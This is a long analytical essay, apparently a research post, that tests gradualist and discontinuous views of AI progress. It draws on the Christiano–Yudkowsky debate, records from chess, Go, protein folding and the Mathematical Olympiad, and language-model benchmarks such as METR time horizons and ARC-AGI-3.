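Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two questions: whether simple changes would make chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple yet powerful change to their AI systems. He put the probability of a "yes" at 50% for the first and 30% for the second. If Christiano needs both answers to be yes, and they are independent, the probability of that is 15%. But Ngo reported only a small shift towards very fast takeoff, because the arguments are speculative and cover only a small part of what matters.

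He considered three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture, and gave each a very rough probability of being the most important:

- Culture is not very useful to a species whose general and social skills are below human level (40%).
- Selection does not directly favour culture in such a species (45%).
- Culture is too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

Christiano's argument fits best if evolution was not selecting directly for language. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, the speaker may lie, and the listener may never reciprocate, so the first individual to use it might gain little. But Ngo notes that many altruistic behaviours have evolved despite such barriers, for example by starting among relatives.

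If culture is not useful until other skills are in place, a designer who aimed at culture from the start might still have seen a steep rise. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that the value of culture increases exponentially with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f, the skill passes down a chain of 1 ÷ (1 − f) people on average, which is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Steady gains in memory or attention could therefore bring accelerating gains in culture. The rise might be less steep for culture as a whole, because some skills are easier to copy than others and would start to accumulate earlier.

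Even if natural selection did miss something simple, AI researchers may miss things too. Ngo gives the example of the field dismissing neural networks after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of these networks. He also doubts that anyone would have predicted the benefits of cultural learning for chimps without having seen an example.

A missed idea can also become more powerful the longer it goes undiscovered. Ngo suspects that insights and computing power now increase each other's effects, though he is very uncertain. Suppose performance grows as the square root of computing power, C^0.5, and a new idea raises the exponent to 0.6. The idea is then worth a 16-fold increase in computing power at a million units of computing power, and a 250-fold increase at a trillion. If computing power doubles every year, the idea brings four years of progress in the first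 case and eight in the second. If insights and computing power are substitutes instead, steady growth in computing power would make progress smoother.

AI developers may also be optimizing something other than general intelligence. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* points out that AI researchers have mostly optimized narrow proxies, because nobody has a true measure of intelligence. Ngo thinks developers might build AGI by training systems on the most easily measured tasks that seem to require intelligence and hoping the skills generalize, as happened with GPT-3. General ability would then be a by-product of training, much as it was of natural selection, even though the developers wanted useful systems.

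A gradualist can reply that developers don't have to find every good idea early, as long as they keep choosing the systems that do the most useful work, which natural selection never did. Ngo also acknowledges that people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so a system that does only half of a job can still be valuable, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. Both are good reasons to expect AI to pass through more useful intermediate stages than apes did.

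### What carries over to AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree more than their exchange suggests. Christiano said it would be no surprise if simple changes could make chimps much better at technology and culture, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on such changes existing. They disagree about when engineers will find the equivalent for AI. If developers find it while their systems are weak and costly to run, it will first appear in a poor product, and usefulness may rise smoothly. If they find it after building up vast computing power and many specialized skills, the same change could make a system much more capable at once.

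Human evolution can't settle that question of timing. It is only weak evidence that optimized metrics jump, because selection was barely acting on the metric that jumped. It is still evidence that a small change in the design of a mind can have very large effects, though "small" is relative, since human brains tripled in size over three million years. Much of the present gap between the species also comes from knowledge that people have accumulated since, and a human who grew up without it would not build a reactor either.

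## Chess, Go, protein folding and mathematics contests

Public contests leave a better record than fossils or old ships, because their organizers publish scores and outsiders know roughly who was competing. The four contests below differ in how much work people had done before a large laboratory joined. They can help test reading (a), that jumps are rarer on metrics people are trying to improve, and reading (b), that this holds only while the effort is steady.

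### Chess

Testers rate chess and Go programs on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score. A player 100 points ahead should score about 64%, and a player 400 points ahead about 91%.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) examined the top year-end ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The top rating rose from about 1,600 to about 3,500, an average of roughly 55 points a year.

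Only 2008 stands out, when the best program was four years ahead of the trend. The association moved some programs to a much faster computer at the same time as a program called Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. Other rating lists that didn't change their hardware also jumped around then, but by about 120 points less. In yearly data, a four-year discontinuity means five years of progress in one year, or about 280 points here. Without the new computer, the jump would have been about 160 points, which is only two years ahead of the trend.

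Programmers have worked on chess since at least 1951, when Alan Turing published a complete chess program. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* finds that programs reached the level of the weakest human players by 1957 at the latest, and that the best machine rating passed the best human rating in 2006. Crossing the human range took about half a century. Most teams were small, and one programmer, Vasik Rajlich, wrote most of the chess program Rybka. Progress was smooth because many such competitors kept improving their programs, and few of them had large budgets.

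The Swedish list also leaves out IBM's Deep Blue, the best-known case of a large company spending heavily on chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on specially built chips, and the list covers only standard hardware. Chess supports reading (a), but this record can't show what effect a sudden increase in spending would have had.

### Go

Small teams also wrote the best Go programs before 2015. In their debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano described Zen, one of the strongest, as mostly one programmer's work. Then DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, put a large team on the game. Its 2016 paper on AlphaGo lists 20 authors. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

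DeepMind published these ratings in 2016 and 2017:

| Program | Elo rating | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 431 | 1 processor |
| Pachi | 1,298 | 16 processors |
| Zen | 1,888 | 8 processors |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 32 processors |
| AlphaGo on one machine, 2015 | 2,890 | 48 processors and 8 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo on many machines, 2015 | 3,140 | 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors |
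| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 3,739 | 48 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 5,185 | 4 of Google's AI chips |

Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go strength even though it added very little to existing AI technology. He said its technical precursors were gradual but would not make a smooth line on a graph of playing ability. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory replacing individual programmers, and thought it amounted to only a few years of progress. He admitted that he didn't know in much detail what had happened in board games, and said his view was closer to a prediction than to an explanation of data he had seen.

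The ratings allow a rough check. If GNU Go represents the best programs of about 2006, when programmers began to use a new search method based on random playouts, then Crazy Stone's rating in 2015 implies progress of about 170 points a year. The single-machine AlphaGo was 961 points above Crazy Stone, a discontinuity of about five years at that rate. The version that beat Lee Sedol was about 1,800 points above Crazy Stone, a discontinuity of about ten years. If progress had slowed to 80 points a year by 2015, as some observers thought, even the single-machine version would have been more than ten years ahead.

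Christiano's "few years" is therefore at the low end of what the ratings allow, though it fits them much better than the word "discontinuity" might suggest. Yudkowsky is right that the trend broke. The old trend did not resume afterwards, since AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 Elo points stronger than the first AlphaGo only two years later. Both men doubted that Elo is reliable so far above human level, so the later gains are harder to interpret than the first one.

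The money helped mainly by paying for the development of AlphaGo's neural networks, rather than for more hardware during games. Running AlphaGo on many machines used about 25 times as much hardware as running it on one and added only 250 points. Most of the lead over Crazy Stone came from the networks, which DeepMind trained for about a month on 50 graphics processors. That was cheap for Google, though not for a hobbyist. In 2015, a small team at Facebook was working on a similar program, which reached about the level of the best existing programs. So the idea of using neural networks was already known, and DeepMind's larger team took it much further.

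Go supports reading (b), because effort and the metric both rose suddenly. It is also consistent with reading (a), since few people had been paying for stronger Go programs before DeepMind did.

DeepMind then tried much the same method on chess, which allows an unusually direct comparison between a crowded field and an uncrowded one. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, DeepMind's AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. That score of about 57% is equivalent to a lead of roughly 50 rating points, or one year of progress at the rate on the Swedish list. In Go, DeepMind had gained at least five years of progress at its first public attempt.

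This comparison is better evidence for reading (a) than either game alone, because the metrics are equally narrow and the newcomer was the same. But it isn't a controlled experiment. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which keeps rating gaps small, and they may have been closer to perfect play than Go programs were. Either factor could have made the jump in chess smaller even if earlier effort had no effect.

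### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the order of those molecules. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organizers choose proteins whose shapes have been measured in the laboratory but not yet published, and competitors submit predictions. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the chain a prediction puts close to its true position.

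On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template, the best team's median score stayed between roughly 30 and 40 from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold and scored almost 60. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87, and its median across all the proteins was 92, which the organizers considered comparable to many laboratory measurements. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about a third of the next best team's.

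If the best score rose by one point a year before 2018, which is a generous estimate, the first AlphaFold was about 17 years ahead of trend. AlphaFold 2 was about ten years ahead of a trend that already included its predecessor. These figures are rough because the proteins change between contests and some sets are harder than others.

The protein-folding score was clearly optimized. About a hundred groups entered each of the later contests, and universities and public agencies had been funding the work for more than two decades. Each group was small, but together they employed far more people than DeepMind's project, whose 2021 paper lists 34 authors. Protein folding therefore belongs in the optimized group if we count the people trying to raise the score. The score jumped twice, which is evidence against reading (a).

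Reading (b) fits the first jump better than the second. A rich laboratory entered between the contests of 2016 and 2018, much as one had in Go. But by 2020 DeepMind had been competing for years, and everyone in the field knew it. AlphaFold 2 also did not need enormous computing power. DeepMind said training took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 or 200 graphics processors. In 2021 an academic team led by David Baker published a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The team had seen DeepMind present its general approach but had not seen its code. Since a university team could nearly match the result within months, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main reason nobody had reached it earlier.

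Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind combined many pieces that already had precedents in AI research, and that only DeepMind knew how to build something so complicated without an example to follow. The Baker team's success fits this account, since its members did have an example. Yudkowsky also stressed that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining a protein's shape.

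Christiano replied that he didn't know how large the research community was or what AlphaFold 2 was good for, and guessed that its value was fairly small. The case for a discontinuity is less clear for economic value than for accuracy. Yudkowsky himself said in 2021 that neither version of AlphaFold had yet had much real-world impact, because regulators take far longer to approve a vaccine than scientists take to design one. The work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which suggests that "fairly small" was too pessimistic about its scientific value. But nobody has shown that the cost of developing a drug fell suddenly in 2020. A gradualist can argue that the metric closest to what drug companies pay for stayed smooth, though the biologists who entered CASP had been trying to raise the accuracy score itself.

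### The Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano found the nearest thing to the bet they had been looking for in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Competitors have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave a probability below 8% that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, and below 4% that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave a probability above 16% that one would win gold.

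Their reasons differed. Yudkowsky thought that theorem proving could improve a lot with the right technique, as Go programs had when neural networks were combined with search. Christiano looked through past contest papers and judged how a machine would do on each problem. He raised his initial estimate when he noticed that four correct answers are sometimes enough for gold. He still thought the hardest problems would be very hard for machines, but the contest's difficulty varies, and with four attempts an AI would probably get one fairly easy year. He thought this kind of luck accounted for most of the chance of gold.

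He also wrote down in advance how the result would change his views. A gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, doubling the weight of his views relative to Christiano's, because he had given a gold medal twice the probability. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, because both had expected that outcome.

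But he denied that the bet could test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. By his account in 2022, theorem proving was a neglected metric, with low past investment, almost no trend to extrapolate, and little economic importance.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, once neglected as a target for AI, began to attract money and effort. In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets announced a $10 million prize fund for an openly shared AI that could win gold. In July 2024 Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42, one short of the gold threshold. It used two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Willison, 2025). People first translated the problems into formal mathematical language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, so even a gold score would not have met the bet's time limits.

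In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. Each used a general language model that worked in ordinary language, within the time limits and without outside tools. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), the contest's coordinators graded Google's answers. OpenAI reported its own score, based on grading by three former medallists, and published its solutions. It also said it had done very little work specific to the contest, a claim outsiders could not check. Google said it had given its model worked solutions and general hints for such problems.

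The median forecast date for an AI gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Yet bettors on prediction markets still thought gold unlikely just before the 2025 contest. One forum commenter thought the market price had fallen largely because no laboratory seemed to be trying. If so, bettors were as unsure whether laboratories were trying as whether AI could win gold.

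Neither model solved the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. He had given gold a higher probability than a solution to that problem. He lost on the gold forecast but was right about the hardest problem. The betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, with Christiano's confirmation.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals reveal little about how fast AI was improving at mathematics. The five solved problems were all of easy or medium difficulty on a scale kept by the American team's coach, Evan Chen. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems that easy. Google had reported in May that its model could solve a harder problem from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved a harder one in 2024. The sixth problem was one of the three hardest since 2000,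 so the contest had no problems in the range where a new ability would have shown. Epoch AI considers reliability the real achievement, because the models had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors in five long proofs.

Christiano had anticipated roughly this kind of luck. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have won silver, and he would have won the bet. A medal turns gradual improvement into a yes-or-no result, so it is a poor measure of whether the improvement was sudden. The best AI score rose by only seven points from 2024 to 2025, though that increase doesn't fully reflect the advance from specialized systems to general models.

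The case can't test reading (a), because the scores had no earlier trend to break. It gives some support to reading (b). AI mathematics improved much faster than Christiano had expected, and in the same years it went from a subject with little funding to one the richest laboratories were competing over.

The competition also seems to have kept any one laboratory from getting far ahead. A smaller company, Harmonic, reported that its system had solved the same five problems in 2025 by writing formal proofs. Three companies using at least two different methods had reached the same result in the same month. By contrast, when AlphaGo appeared, the best program from outside DeepMind was almost a thousand rating points behind.

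## Language models: smooth averages and uneven individual skills

The systems that won gold at the 2025 olympiad were language models, programs that learn by predicting text. They are a good test of the gradualist claim because engineers know exactly which metric training optimizes. That metric has improved smoothly for years, but many of the skills people want from them have developed unevenly.

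### The metric that training lowers

A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training loss measures how bad these predictions are. For each word that really did come next, engineers calculate

loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to that word)

and then average over all the words. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit on it, and a model that gave it 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Developers train the model by gradient descent to lower this average.

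Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a regular curve as developers use larger models, more text and more computing power. Loss was roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so a tenfold increase in computing power cut loss by about 11%. Nobody has fully explained this regularity. It probably comes partly from the averaging that smooths progress in busy fields, because predicting text draws on thousands of separate skills that a model learns at different times.

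Developers optimize loss very heavily, and it falls smoothly, as the gradualist claim predicts, but customers buy models for what they can do rather than for their loss.

### The dispute over GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, showed the difference between a language model's loss, or prediction error, and its usefulness. In a 2021 forum discussion of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, one commenter plotted loss on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. He estimated that GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. GPT-3 was also the first language model that many people found useful for tasks it had no special training for. A user could describe a task in ordinary language, add a few examples and often get a usable answer.

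A critic replied that the straight line was precise but measured the wrong thing, because nobody could have known from the graph what level of loss would make a model useful, or what level would let one break into computers. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky agreed, and compared using the graph to trying to predict the date of the Moon landing from a trend in human brain size. Another, who appears to be Christiano, answered that he was happy to predict benchmark scores and what people would pay for AI, and doubted that his opponents could predict any measurable quantity better.

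Some skills did follow loss closely. One commenter pointed to a Google study of chatbots, in which human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were rose almost in a straight line as prediction error fell. Arithmetic behaved differently in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested GPT-3 in several sizes. The second-largest version got about half of two-digit additions right and fewer than 10% of three-digit ones. The largest, about 13 times the size, got 100% and 80% right, respectively.

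OpenAI was not trying to improve GPT-3's addition, which got better as a by-product of lowering the loss. Under the rule of naming the metric first, addition was therefore a neglected metric that jumped, which fits reading (a). But nearly all of GPT-3's useful abilities were by-products in the same sense, which counts against reading (c), the forecast that developers will be optimizing important abilities before they become important.

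### How steady gains make a test jump

A test score can jump even when the skill behind it improves steadily. Suppose a model must get all 32 steps of a task right, and its mistakes are independent. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p³².

| Success per step | Success on the 32-step task | Longest task it completes at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
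| 80% | 0.08% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 3.4% | 6 steps |
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps |

A tester who scored only the whole task would see almost nothing, then a little, then success half the time.

Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on which trend the tester assumes. Suppose the error rate per step halves every year, so that accuracy per step takes one year to go from 80% to 90% and 2.3 years to go from 90% to 98%. If the tester draws a straight line through the first two scores, the third is about 12 years ahead of it. If the tester assumes exponential growth, the third is about a year and a half behind, because the score rose 43-fold in the first year and only 15-fold over the next 2.3. The last column of the table avoids this problem because the length of task a model can manage roughly doubles whenever its error rate halves, so it grows at a steady percentage.

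The formula is only a guide, because real models can notice and repair their mistakes, and some mistakes make others more likely. The jump it describes still matters to users, because someone who needs all 32 steps done has little use for a model that succeeds in one attempt in 30, even if its accuracy per step is rising smoothly.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers argued about the same effect under the name of emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, uses the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They collected dozens of tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size, then improved sharply. They noted that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

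Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed the apparent sudden emergence of abilities to how tests were scored. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic by counting wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size.

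Later work supported parts of both accounts. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of the same models from different random starting points. On some tasks, each copy tended either to learn the skill or to fail. The share of copies that learned it changed continuously with model size, but a researcher who trained only one copy at each size could see a sudden jump in performance.

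A smooth quantity often underlies a jump, but predicting the jump requires knowing which quantity to track and where the threshold is. These studies also compare models by size or loss, not by date, so a sharp rise with size could still take years if developers released models of every intermediate size.

### Two smooth measures of general ability

Since late 2024, many leading systems have been reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions to tasks such as coding and mathematics. Developers therefore now optimize some useful skills directly, as well as prediction.

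The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis sorted the models by type and found that the scores of record-setting reasoning models rose in a straight line, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the models before them.

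Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but the initial jump was small. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, scored about 8 points above the older trend in December 2024, or a little over a year of progress at the old rate. By September 2026, the best models were more than three years ahead of that trend because the faster pace had lasted for two years.

The new trend closely predicted the score of a later model. Epoch AI fitted the trend to models released up to June 2026, and it reaches 165.3 in early September. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166, less than a month earlier than the trend predicted.

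METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses a more natural unit, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

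Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Taken at face value, this puts Opus 4.6 only about two and a half months ahead of trend. A ten-year jump would require a horizon hundreds of millions of times longer.

Even the doubling may be due to measurement error. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to more than 60, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a stricter measure from METR's data, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. The two models score almost the same on it, at 66 and 70 minutes.

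The choice of tasks affects older figures too. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's estimates show fast and fairly steady growth up to early 2026, but with this limit they can't show whether a jump has happened since.

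### Two tests that rose from near zero

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps most of the games private. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ordinary people can solve every game, and that the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

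The table compares scores on the private games with Epoch AI's index. All these runs used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 155.9 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 158.7 | 0.43% |
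| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 166 | 62.7% |

The April scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reposted the Opus 4.8 score, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

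Sol and Opus 5 came out two weeks apart and scored half a point apart on the index, well within its margin of error. But on ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol. Nobody could have predicted how well either model would play from its index score alone.

AI Impacts' formula is of little use here because there are too few scores, over only six months, to establish a trend that a new score could break. The first threefold rise took about ten weeks and added one point. At that rate, the step to 7.8% equaled one to two years of progress. The later steps equaled less than a year each because the trend was already so steep. ARC Prize nevertheless described Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

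Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, rose almost as much. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, when that tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% for Astra.

The two figures refer to different problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the whole collection and replaced the 50 original Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. Each problem in the new set is worth more than two percentage points. There were also models in between. OpenAI's own comparison, as reproduced by Vellum, lists Opus 5 at 73% and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, at 88%. Astra's lead over Fable 5 is therefore about four problems. Even that lead is uncertain, because TNW reports that after publication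 OpenAI changed its figure for the newer Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

The Tier 4 score rose from about 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months, even though several rich companies were competing at mathematics. But their scores stayed close near the end, much as they did at the olympiad.

### Why these tests jumped

A gradualist would attribute the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores to neglect, because the test was new and hardly anyone had tried to raise the score. At least three other explanations, none involving effort, could account for some of the rise.

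**Designers build new tests from tasks that current models fail.** ARC Prize says it designs each version around the remaining gap between AI and people. A test selected this way must start near zero, and its score can hardly do anything but rise. But this selection explains the low start better than the steep climb. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was also designed to be too hard for the models of its day. Lee reports that its best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in April 2026, much more slowly than ARC-AGI-3's.

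**Scores have a floor and a ceiling.** When a score can only run from 0 to 100%, it tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A common correction is to use odds, the score divided by its distance from 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, the four successive records multiplied the odds by about 3, 6, 5 and 4. Measured in odds, the rise from 30% to 63% was smaller than the unnoticed rise from 1.5% to 7.8%. But the odds rose more than 300-fold in under six months, so the limits of the scale explain why the gains in percentage points grew, but not why progress was so fast.

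ARC Prize's scoring rule exaggerates the shape further. For each level, it divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the model used and squares the result. A model that matches the person gets 100% for the level, one that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number, so slower play scores nothing. Later levels also count for more, and a model can reach them only by finishing the earlier ones.

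These rules would turn a gradual gain in efficiency into a late surge, but the replays suggest that the main cause was a sudden change in whether models understood the games. ARC Prize found that once a leading model worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to solve games long before they could solve them efficiently.

**Existing models could do more than the standard harness allowed.** OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) pointed out that the official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarize old material, as the model does in OpenAI's products, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*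 (2026) reports that the same model reached 85.1% on those games in a more elaborate harness, with instructions to write and test a program that predicted how each game would behave.

Sol therefore had much unused improvement, of the kind that builds up on neglected metrics. But public games are easier than private ones, and anyone who has seen them can tailor a harness to them. ARC Prize found that one such harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another game.

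Astra's results show how much a harness can matter on games the designers had not seen. Astra scored 99.9% on the private set with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, and 96.7% in the same harness even with its reasoning effort turned off. TNW notes that many reports compare the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still a very large rise for two months.

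### Did laboratories target the tests first?

If neglect explains the jumps, people should have started working on a metric shortly before scores rose or at about the same time. The record of ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, partly fits. In 2020 a contest with $20,000 in prizes drew 913 teams, and the winner scored about 20%. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024, when a contest with much larger prizes attracted over 1,430 teams and the best entries passed 50%. OpenAI's reasoning models made similar gains at about the same time. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 53% on a moderate setting by May 2025.

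More money and a new method arrived together, so this record doesn't show how much each contributed. Having 913 teams was not enough to make progress smooth, though few had large budgets.

The big laboratories' interest is easiest to see after the first rise. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported scores on the ARC tests in 2025. Models also seem to have trained on similar puzzles. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' own code for colours, in which 3 stands for green, without being given it. ARC Prize concluded that laboratories had trained on such material, deliberately or by accident.

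For ARC-AGI-3, the order is less clear. Outsiders were working on it from the start, and ARC Prize (2026) awarded a $37,500 prize for the best open solutions up to the end of June. OpenAI published its study of the test on 29 July, about five weeks before Astra's result, so its researchers were paying attention by then. But Opus 5 had already reached 30.2%, and there is no public record of whether Anthropic trained it on similar games. The jump could have come from new effort at the laboratories, generally better reasoning and memory, or both.

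WeirdML V2 is a useful comparison because laboratories seem not to have optimized for it. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without access to tools. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures of AI ability and found one in every measure except WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on working under such tight limits.

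If Epoch AI's suggestion is right, this case is evidence against reading (a), because the neglected metric moved smoothly while the targeted ones changed pace. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

### What an average can hide

Like other broad metrics, Epoch AI's index averages out differences between its parts. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had consistently done better on software tests than their general scores implied, and worse on mathematics. Astra showed the opposite pattern, setting a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scoring only 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

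The same model can look like no advance on a different mixture of tests. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, another testing company, the same as the model it replaced. Within that index, some scores had improved a lot and others had worsened a lot. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's rate of invented answers on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, and that it did better on simulated projects lasting several weeks. According to TNW, it got worse at customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

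This kind of average is useful for judging the overall pace of AI, which is close to what Christiano meant to forecast, but it gives little warning of jumps in particular skills. Between March and September 2026, Epoch AI's index rose by 7 or 8 points, a normal amount for six months, while models went from failing at nearly every unfamiliar game to mastering most of them. Puzzle games matter little in themselves, but the index would have looked almost the same if models had instead gained a dangerous skill, such as breaking into well-defended computers.

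## AI revenue as a test of smooth progress

AI companies have an obvious reason to raise their revenue, so it is not a neglected metric. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about which past advances people had cared about beforehand. Christiano said the only general test that avoided such disputes was whether something was worth a lot of money.

The gradualist claim is compatible with very fast revenue growth. It rules out a product that goes from earning nothing to earning an enormous sum in one step, when no earlier product had earned even a tenth as much for similar work. As with Bitcoin, it is fair to compare a new product with those already sold for the same purpose.

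### The 2021 forecast for coding assistants

When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked, OpenAI had just released Codex, a model that turned written descriptions into computer code and powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a high level. Christiano thought it was still almost useless and would improve steadily as developers enlarged it. He argued that the size of any jump depends on whether developers build the first version of a technology before or after the point when it would be a very big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before.

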